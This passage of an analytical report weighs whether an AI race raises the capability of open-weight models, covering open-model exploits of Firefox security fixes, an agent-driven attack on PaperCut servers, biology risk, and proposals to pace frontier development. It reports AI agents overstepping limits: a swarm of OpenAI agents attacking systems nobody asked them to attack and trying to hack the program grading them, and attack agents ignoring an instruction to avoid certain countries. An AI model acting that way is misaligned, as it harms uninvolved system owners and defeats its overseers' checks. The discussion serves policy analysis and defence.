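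Commercial demand weakens the comparison with nuclear arms races. A missile is a continuing expense, but a better AI model earns money that its developer can spend on more chips. In Richardson's equations, that could turn the cost term, which normally slows a buildup, into a source of growth. If its coefficient, a, were −0.1 a year, one side's stock would grow by about 10 percent a year even with no rival and no grievance. The United States would have lost its main reason to build hydrogen bombs if the Soviet Union had disappeared in 1950, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still be competing for the same customers if every Chinese AI developer disappeared tomorrow.

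## Whether harm depends on the open level or on the size of the lead

Even if rivalry speeds up the frontier and followers keep pace, the ratchet objection holds only if followers also publish their weights and the stronger open models do more harm than good. At the end of 2026, enough developers still publish their weights to keep the open level rising. The amount of harm this does depends largely on how quickly people can repair what a new model can attack.

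### Who still publishes

Of the leading developers, Moonshot has been the most consistent in publishing its weights. It published those of Kimi K3 in July, less than two weeks after announcing the model, and those of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. Z.ai was more cautious with GLM-5.3 in August. It held the weights back for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

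Alibaba has repeatedly changed its policy on releasing model weights. Jordamøn (2026), who writes the newsletter AI Central, dates the company's move towards closed models to Qwen3-Max in September 2025. In spring 2026 Alibaba released three closed models within three days. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* describes a later closed flagship, though Alibaba was still publishing the weights of weaker models. In August it opened a Max model for the first time, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*. Three months later it launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights.

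Meta has wavered on open models too. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for them publicly and at length in July 2024, then wrote a year later that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. Amazon's December 2026 comparison of open models still includes one from Meta, but Meta no longer makes the most capable open model.

### Why developers publish, and why they might stop

Publishing a model eases a shortage of chips and is also a cheap way for a little-known company to win users. In *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, Lambert (2026) writes that Chinese developers have taken every easy marketing win of this kind for a year or two. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on a Saturday in June, just after export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5.

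The drawback of releasing an open model is that other companies can sell it, and the developer earns nothing from those sales unless the licence demands a share. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, an American company that hosts models for customers, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026) reports that Alibaba gave Qwen3.8-Max a custom licence with a $50 million revenue threshold for competing coding assistants and hosting services. Forkast reads the release as an attempt to build a platform rather than a gift. If so, Alibaba had good reason to close the next model once that looked more profitable.

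The Chinese state's motives are less clear. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) shows city officials promoting Kimi K3 within days of its announcement. This reflects local pride more than national policy, but the officials would hardly have promoted the model if they thought releasing it openly was dangerous.

### What happens if followers close their models

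One company's decision to close its models matters little while others still publish theirs. If five developers can each match the frontier within a few months, and each independently has a 50 percent chance of publishing, the chance that at least one publishes is 97 percent (1 − 0.5⁵). In practice, the decisions are not independent. An order from the Chinese government could close every Chinese model at once, and a drop in potential earnings could gradually lead open developers to close their models.

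If all the strong followers closed their models, the open level would stop rising, however fast the frontier advanced. Followers would still learn from leaders, so racing would still strengthen rival companies and governments, as in Gwern's version of the argument. But those companies would control how people used their models, and much of the concern specific to open weights would disappear.

Nothing like that has happened yet. Alibaba's reversals suggest that it could, and that it could also reverse again.

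### Two accounts of the danger

On one account, harm depends on the absolute capability of open models, because some attacks need only a model that is good enough. jyn (2026), in *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, points out that people have already published versions of Z.ai's smaller GLM-5.3 Flash that no longer refuse harmful requests. jyn estimates that the hardware to run the model costs $5,000 to $15,000.

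On the other account, harm depends on the size of the lead. Defenders who get the better model first can find and fix weaknesses, leaving fewer for attackers to exploit once an open model reaches the same ability.

A simple sum shows when each account is right:

time exposed = repair time − warning time (or zero, if that is negative)

Repair time and warning time both start when defenders first have a model with the new ability, and warning time ends when an open model has it too. If a repair takes three months and the warning time is six months, the lead prevents any exposure. If a repair takes ten years, a six-month warning still leaves nine and a half years of exposure. In that case, when the open model arrives matters far more than the size of the lead.

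If racing speeds up the leader and the lag stays the same, the quick repair is still finished before open models catch up, but for the slow repair the whole period of exposure comes sooner.

### What Firefox's developers did with a head start

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provides the best evidence for the second account. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 helped Mozilla find 22 security bugs. Mozilla's developers then built a system in which a model searches one part of the code at a time and writes a test to prove that each suspected bug is real. With an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, this system found 271 bugs that Mozilla fixed in a single release.

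According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), 180 of the 271 bugs were serious ones that ordinary browsing could trigger. One of the bugs Mozilla has described was 20 years old. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The model repeatedly tried, without success, to escape the browser's protective layers by a route that Mozilla had closed with an earlier design change.

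Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that this should favour defenders in the long run. An attacker needs only one flaw and can spend months of expert work looking for it, while a defender has to find them all. If machines can find flaws with little expert work, the attacker loses that advantage. Mozilla reports that Mythos Preview found no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found, and concludes that "the defects are finite". It adds that software written by AI could become too complex for people to understand, in which case the number of bugs might grow.

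By November, a newer model had found 81 more Firefox vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Some may have been in code written since April, but each stronger model probably also finds vulnerabilities the last one missed. If so, defenders would have to repeat the search with every new model to stay safe.

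Firefox is also unusually well defended. Over 100 people contributed code to the effort, and Anthropic gave Mozilla early access. Most software has neither.

Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed that the technology favours defenders, provided they can fix the flaws and get the fixes to users quickly. An open model tested that condition six months later.

### What GLM 5.3 did with the fixes

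Mozilla's source code is public, so anyone can read a security fix before the corrected browser reaches users, an interval known as the patch gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes the Epoch AI experiments mentioned earlier, which tested what an attacker could do in this gap. GLM 5.3 received only information that was public on the day each version of Firefox came out, and it produced a working attack on all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. Opening the attacker's web page would have been enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer.

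Each attack cost about $1,000, which covers only the computing for one version after the researchers had everything ready. They spent over $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including early experiments and a realistic offline test environment. The six attacks account for about $6,000 of this. If an attacker spent the other $94,000 once and then attacked a new version every week for a year, the average would be about $2,800 per version. That is still cheap for a criminal group, though it leaves out wages and the work of getting people to visit the page.

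Published fixes alone were not enough for the attacks on the most recent versions, which also needed a second, unpublished flaw. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) ("Open model turns patches into exploits") reports that the model found this flaw again in every attempt. Either the search with Mythos Preview had missed it or somebody had introduced it after that search. Mozilla fixed it on October 27, which should make similar attacks harder.

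The same approach failed against Google Chrome after about $100,000 of computing. Ament and colleagues don't take this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since the approach might succeed with a stronger open model or better instructions. They make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

None of the companies hosting GLM 5.3 blocked the work, though the researchers had presented it as a security exercise. Earlier in 2026, frontier models could barely carry out this kind of attack. Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try to exploit Firefox bugs several hundred times, at a cost of about $4,000. It succeeded in two cases, against a test version with some protections removed.

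### Whether a few months is long enough

In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM 5.3's hacking skill was 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. Defenders with the best models had that lead, but users of an up-to-date browser were still exposed. The lead helped Mozilla find old flaws, but each fix it published started a new and much shorter race between attackers trying to exploit the flaw and Mozilla getting the fix to users.

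In June, Anthropic tested how quickly several Claude models could turn recent security fixes into working exploits, with the models' safeguards switched off (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*). Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes, the first in under an hour. It also built eight from 21 fixes to the Windows kernel, whose source code is not public, at about $2,000 each. Keeping source code secret therefore gives only partial protection, at least against the best models.

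| What happens | How long it takes |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's first Firefox exploit | under 1 hour |
| GLM 5.3's fastest Firefox attack | about 12 hours |
| Microsoft's managed service offers a Windows update to 90% of a company's devices | typically 7 days, with a forced restart on day 11 |
| A published Firefox fix reaches a release, for the fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied | 19 days (median) |
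| Router and phone updates reach users | often weeks or months |
| Open models match the closed frontier at hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Fixing many bugs at once can temporarily increase the danger. If fixes wait 19 days for release and an attacker needs two days to exploit the bug behind one, then 17 days' worth of bugs are exploitable at any moment. That is about 14 bugs at 25 fixes a month, and about 240 at 423 a month. If every fix went out in the next weekly release, the 240 would fall to about 25. Most bugs are not enough on their own to break into Firefox, but an attacker with more to choose from is more likely to find a useful combination.

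Firefox and Chrome have moved to weekly updates. Ament and colleagues also recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and avoid publishing several fixes at once that an attacker could combine. But secrecy has limits. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026), Schneier quotes a programmer whose agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it involved, before a public fix existed.

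Browsers are easier to update than many other systems. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) notes that companies often have to test an update first, in case it crashes their systems, and then find time to shut those systems down. Xiao and colleagues point to industrial control systems and medical devices, where updates may be possible only at fixed times or may depend on the manufacturer. A six-month lead is enough for a well-staffed software project to fix most of the flaws that current models can find, but not for a hospital that replaces its scanners every ten years.

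### Attacks outside the laboratory

On August 31, 2026, an attacker used AI agents to write exploits for two flaws in PaperCut, a program that schools and offices use to manage printing, according to *Agents Gone Wild* by the security company GreyNoise. GreyNoise thinks the attacker was probably a Russian speaker. Markovic (2026), in *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*, reports break-ins on 440 servers in 48 countries.

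Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, add that the flaws had been public for only four days, that half the victims were schools, and that the agents ignored an instruction to avoid 28 countries. They also say the attacker used a cheap open-weight model. Their article appeared in the newsletter of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, so the claim about the model would be stronger if it came from the investigators.

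If the claim is right, this is the clearest case so far of harm that depended on the absolute capability of open models. Better closed models existed, but they didn't protect schools that had not yet updated their print servers. Still, the attacker might have managed with an older open model and more effort, or with a closed model until its developer noticed. The case shows that open models are good enough to do damage, but not how much less damage a slightly weaker one would have done.

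Other attackers are also working on turning security patches into exploits. Laurente-Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*, reports that in November Google found a system designed for this.

### Why biology is different

Defences against disease take much longer than software updates. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about eleven months, a record, to get from the virus's published genetic sequence to authorisation, and vaccinating most of the world's adults took far longer. Even eleven months is longer than the lag of open models on most measures.

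A lead in AI doesn't let defenders start on a vaccine early, because nobody can make a vaccine for a disease that does not exist yet. A software developer, by contrast, can search its own code for flaws before anyone attacks. Defenders who are warned of a biological threat can take more general measures, such as improving disease surveillance, stockpiling protective equipment and checking who orders synthetic DNA, but governments need years for most of these. The view that harm depends on the absolute level of open models therefore fits biology better than software, and the ratchet objection is stronger for biology as well.

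It is uncertain how much a more capable open model would help someone who wants to cause an outbreak, because that person also needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill, none of which a downloaded model directly supplies. Developers can also probably leave dangerous biology out of a model's training without making it much worse at anything customers want. If every leading open developer did this, the general capability of open models could keep rising while their skill in biology did not. Hacking is harder to leave out, because a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs already has much of what it needs to exploit them. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026) reports that, according to Z.ai, GLM-5.3's hacking ability grew faster than the company expected during later training.

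### What a higher open level is good for

Defenders use open models too. In its own tests, Semgrep, which sells security software, found that GLM-5.3 detected flaws about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 for much less money. Z.ai claims its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A small project that Anthropic or OpenAI would not select for early access can run an open model itself, on code it does not want to send to another company. The project still needs people to fix the flaws the model finds.

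Researchers also gain from open models, because people outside the company can examine the weights directly, retrain the model and repeat one another's experiments. A closed developer doesn't have to allow any of this. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* lists a technical report and several pieces of Moonshot's own software among the materials released with the model.

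Competition from open models may be their largest financial benefit. Cloutier and colleagues consider GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that produced Anthropic's revenue, and describe fears that cheap open models will wipe out the leaders' profit margins. That would hurt the leaders' investors but help nearly everyone who buys AI. Open models also protect customers from losing access overnight, as Fable 5's users did in June.

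Most of these benefits come from having open models at all, which would still have happened with slower progress, so they don't settle whether racing is worthwhile. If racing makes open models reach each level five months sooner, as in the earlier illustration, the world gets five extra months of cheaper software and better tools for defenders, but has five fewer months to prepare. Mozilla could probably cope with that, since its repairs took weeks once it had the right model. Losing those months would be a serious problem for most owners of print servers, routers and medical devices, and a bigger one for governments preparing for a biological attack.

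## What would happen if the leading developers slowed down

Slowing frontier development would give governments and software owners more time to prepare, provided that open models slowed down too. In July 2026 the signatories of a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to support an international effort to make it possible to limit how fast frontier capability grows without stopping development. According to Fortune (2026), they think the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to do this.

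*America First*, the August essay mentioned earlier, examines whether pacing needs an international agreement at all. People who say that America cannot slow down alone often also say that Chinese developers advance by copying American models. Slowing the American companies would slow everyone if that copying is essential, but would give up the lead if it is not.

The author doesn't favour an immediate global slowdown, but likes the idea of avoiding a treaty because global negotiations are slow. Chinese leaders have already warned against "new historical injustices" in AI.

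The claim that Chinese developers copy American models is consistent with the claim that they would overtake American developers who slowed down, if they depend on those models only partly or temporarily. But anyone who makes both claims should say how much Chinese developers depend on American models, or when that dependence will end.

### What Amodei has proposed and what Anthropic has done

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.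 OpenAI has already slowed down briefly, pausing training for two weeks after the incident, as Kahn (2026) reports in Fortune.

Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this by itself.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
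3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

He thinks that even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk, and that the United States could keep its lead under coordinated pacing. Karpf, who objects to letting the industry regulate itself, says that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and SpaceX's head, Elon Musk, responded favourably.

In the November sequel, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes a law to slow it down. Companies would have to assess the risks of new models, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a model whose safeguards lagged behind its capabilities. To limit how fast AI improves AI, a company that had trained a much stronger model would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future models more capable.

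Without waiting for a law, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to alignment projects.

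As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

### How much time these steps would gain

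A model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), who reports this estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low. The main reason the effect is so small is probably that Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the training run that starts in January can use whatever the researchers have learned since November.

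The 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic kept it up for as long as AI is rapidly speeding up AI research. Lifland gives estimates for two milestones and for the longer wait that Amodei wants the law to require.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

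If a company waits two weeks before using each new model, the delays can add up to more than two weeks. Suppose each new model would double the speed of the company's research. During a 14-day wait, the company does 14 days' work at the old speed when it could have done 28. Making up the difference takes 7 days at the new speed, so two waits set the company back two weeks, and four set it back four weeks.

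These figures are medians of very wide distributions. The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic has promised only an experiment, and if OpenAI and Google don't wait as well, one of them could move ahead.

None of this adequately tests the argument in *America First*. If all frontier progress had stopped for six weeks and open developers had kept up their pace, they would have closed almost half of the 93-day lag that Raschka measured. A delay of 2 or 3 days would not show up in the data.

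### What the gap would look like during a slowdown

The present lag is a poor guide to what would happen if the leaders slowed down, as tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, point out. They want American companies to pace themselves even if no deal with China is possible, so they ask how large the gap between the two countries would be during a slowdown. They divide the sources of Chinese capability into two groups:

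- **Homegrown:** Chinese compute, talent and data.
- **US-derived:** smuggled chips, distillation, practice environments bought from suppliers, espionage and returning researchers, and help from American models in doing research.

They think distillation deserves particular attention, because it plausibly has a large effect and is relatively easy to stop.

If American companies slowed down, only some of the US-derived sources of Chinese progress would shrink. Distillation would bring fewer new skills, because better American models to learn from would come out less often, and researchers returning to China would know fewer new techniques. But smuggled chips would run just as fast, and an engineer who uses Claude to write training code would get the same help as before. Chinese developers could therefore owe much of their progress to American sources and still keep advancing for some time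 after the slowdown.

The earlier example of three imaginary followers shows how much this matters. Each follower starts 4 months behind a leader that gains 2 points a month. The leader reaches a dangerous ability in month 15, and open models reach it in month 19. If the leader slows to 1 point a month, it reaches that ability in month 30 instead.

| Follower | Open models reach the dangerous ability | What happens to the lead |
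|---|---|---|
| Dependent | month 34 | settles at 4 months again |
| Half-dependent | month 30.2 | shrinks almost to nothing |
| Mostly independent | month 19.8 | disappears after about 8 months |

*America First* is right about the dependent follower. In that case, slowing the leader delays the dangerous open model by 15 months without reducing warning time. If the follower is mostly independent, it overtakes the slowed leader, and the dangerous open model arrives less than a month later than it otherwise would.

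If the follower is half-dependent on the leader, the slowdown delays the dangerous open model by 11 months, which is a large benefit. But defenders get less than a week's warning, because the leader reaches the dangerous ability only just before the follower does.

In this model, a leader keeps its lead as long as it progresses at least as fast as its follower could alone. The half-dependent follower gains 1 point a month by itself, so the leader can halve its speed but go no slower. If the leader stopped, this follower would catch up in five and a half months. Anyone planning a slowdown therefore most needs to know how fast followers can progress alone, and nobody has measured this. In Gan's main example, it is about a fifth of the follower's total progress, which would allow a drastic slowdown, but that fraction is calculated from assumed catch-up times.

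### When dependence might end

Anthropic attributes Chinese labs' closeness to American ones to talent, restricted chips and distillation, but it also warns that the United States must act to stay ahead. Both claims can be true if Chinese labs depend only partly on American ones, since their talent is homegrown. Anthropic does not say how much progress Chinese labs would still make if American models stopped improving.

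There is good evidence that Chinese developers still depend on American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The review found Chinese organisations using increasingly sophisticated ways to train domestic models on American output. This shows that the practice is common, but a developer may use American output because it is cheap, even if it could manage without it.

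China's dependence on American companies might end when it can make its own chips in significant numbers. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that this could happen in the early 2030s if America enforces its export controls poorly, and in the late 2030s if it enforces them well and extends them to key equipment and components. CEPA, a think tank, expects China to reach advanced AI capability "probably within a handful of years", however much distillation contributes. If these estimates are roughly right, American companies could slow down for a year or two while China still depended on them, but probably not for a decade.

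Followers might also stop depending on the leading developers once open models become good enough at AI research. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year ago, and attributes much of the increase to help from AI, according to ABC News. When open models can provide similar help, followers will have a source of new ideas that doesn't depend on American companies. They would still have fewer chips to run such models and test the ideas, but a slowdown would probably hold them back more if it began before open models reached that point.

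### The fear of being overtaken

In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) argues that a country can win the AI race either by owning the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. Leavy says Amodei's slowdown plan threatens both routes. Inspections, pre-release tests and an owner able to withdraw a faulty model do not suit open weights. Leavy writes that China already leads in open models and that people downloaded Qwen three billion times in six months.

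A slowdown that covered only closed models would leave American companies free to compete for downloads, which measure popularity. If the rules also covered open models, America would lose influence over what people build on. The capability level of open models would fall much less than that influence, because the best open model is already Chinese.

Sources disagree about how much ordinary safety rules slow a company down. Astral Codex Ten argues that their effect on the race is so small that even its direction is uncertain. Strange Loop Canon summarises the estimated cost as 1 to 2 percent of training costs and replies that this leaves out friction. Its example is Facebook's legal department, which employs about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 people but slows its work by far more than 2.5 percent. That seems plausible, though it is a guess about one company. If it is right, rules that look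 cheap could slow the United States down more than it intends.

How much a country would be harmed by losing the lead depends on how AI develops. Strange Loop Canon suggests that if AI remains a powerful but ordinary technology, a country that comes second will be where Europe is today, which is "not that bad", but that if AI becomes something like a god, losing would be permanent. Bauschard objects that Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead is more asserted than demonstrated, because Amodei does not explain which capabilities China would lead in, by how much or for how long.

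A single company faces a similar choice regarding its American rivals. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley imagines that building advanced AI quickly has an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic does it and 60 percent if anyone else does. Anthropic would then make things worse by stopping alone, but might improve everyone's odds by persuading all the companies to slow down. The numbers are illustrative, and a company that overestimated how careful it was would reason the same way.

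### Slower release without slower research

A company could appear to slow down by releasing models less often while its private models kept improving. *America First* treats this partly as an advantage, because American companies could slow the progress that followers see while keeping their real lead. But much of the danger would remain, because a company can lose control of a model it has never released. The incident that alarmed Amodei involved agents acting outside their instructions.

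Outsiders cannot easily tell a real slowdown from a pause in pretraining that would have happened anyway. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages of training regardless. Someone replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could check more reliably, and Amodei considers them the key to verifying any promise about pacing.

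Evaluators also need to verify a limit that would actually slow progress. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, so a company could keep a promise to delay pretraining and still make its existing models far more capable. Lifland therefore thinks it is more promising to limit how much compute companies use for AI research than to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety, as Amodei proposes.

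### Whether a long slowdown needs an agreement with China

Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time is needed. He thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and by 14 months at most. A slowdown of many years would outlast that lead, so Lifland concludes that America probably needs an agreement with China.

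He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that America is serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, America would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. During a complete pause, the half-dependent follower would catch up in less than six months. The plan therefore also relies on either substantial Chinese dependence or a quick deal.

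Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an AI deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States needs the threat of throttling to bring China to a mutual agreement. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but falls far short of a limit on capability.

American companies could still slow down together before any treaty exists. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests it may be good to start with domestic regulation. A joint slowdown would also be the best available test of how much followers depend on the leaders, because open models would start improving more slowly within months if they depended heavily on American progress.

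However, the leader could lose its lead before the test gave a clear result. In the illustration above, the three followers would be only 2 to 5 points behind after six months, too close together for current measurements to separate reliably. After a year they would be easier to tell apart, but the mostly independent one would already be about 3 points ahead of the leader. A country running this test would therefore want to keep enough spare chips and staff to speed up again.

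### Slowing capability, slowing release or holding followers back

Each of these policies can delay a dangerous open model, but their effects on the lead differ greatly. The table shows the results for the half-dependent follower. "Holding back" the follower means using measures such as chip controls and restrictions on distillation to halve both its own research pace and the rate at which it learns from the leader.

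| Policy | Leader has the dangerous ability | Open models have it | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | month 15 | month 19 | 4 months |
| Leader releases each model three months later | month 15 | month 21.8 | 6.8 months |
| Follower held back by half | month 15 | month 25.4 | 10.4 months |
| Leader slowed by half | month 30 | month 30.2 | less than a week |
| Leader slowed and follower held back | month 30 | month 38 | 8 months |

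Delaying release helps least, and the table probably overstates its benefit. The calculation assumes that followers learn only from released models, but they also learn from announcements and from people who change jobs. The extra warning time also helps only those defenders to whom the leader gives access to the private model.

Holding followers back lengthens the lead and delays the dangerous open model by about six months. Something like this may already be happening. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could put Chinese models up to nine months behind. But holding followers back doesn't slow the leader, so it gives nobody more time to learn how to control the most capable models.

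Slowing the leader does give people that time, and it delays the open model more than any of the other single policies, but it removes nearly all of the warning time. That would be a bad trade for software like Firefox, which its developers can repair within a few months, and a better one for medical devices or pandemic preparations, where the work takes years.

Combining the last two policies delays the open model by 19 months and doubles the warning time. Amodei's plan similarly pairs domestic pacing with continued export controls. But halving a follower's progress would be hard, and chip controls on China would not affect American open-weight developers. A domestic pacing law would also have to cover companies such as Amazon, or their open models could keep approaching the slowed frontier.
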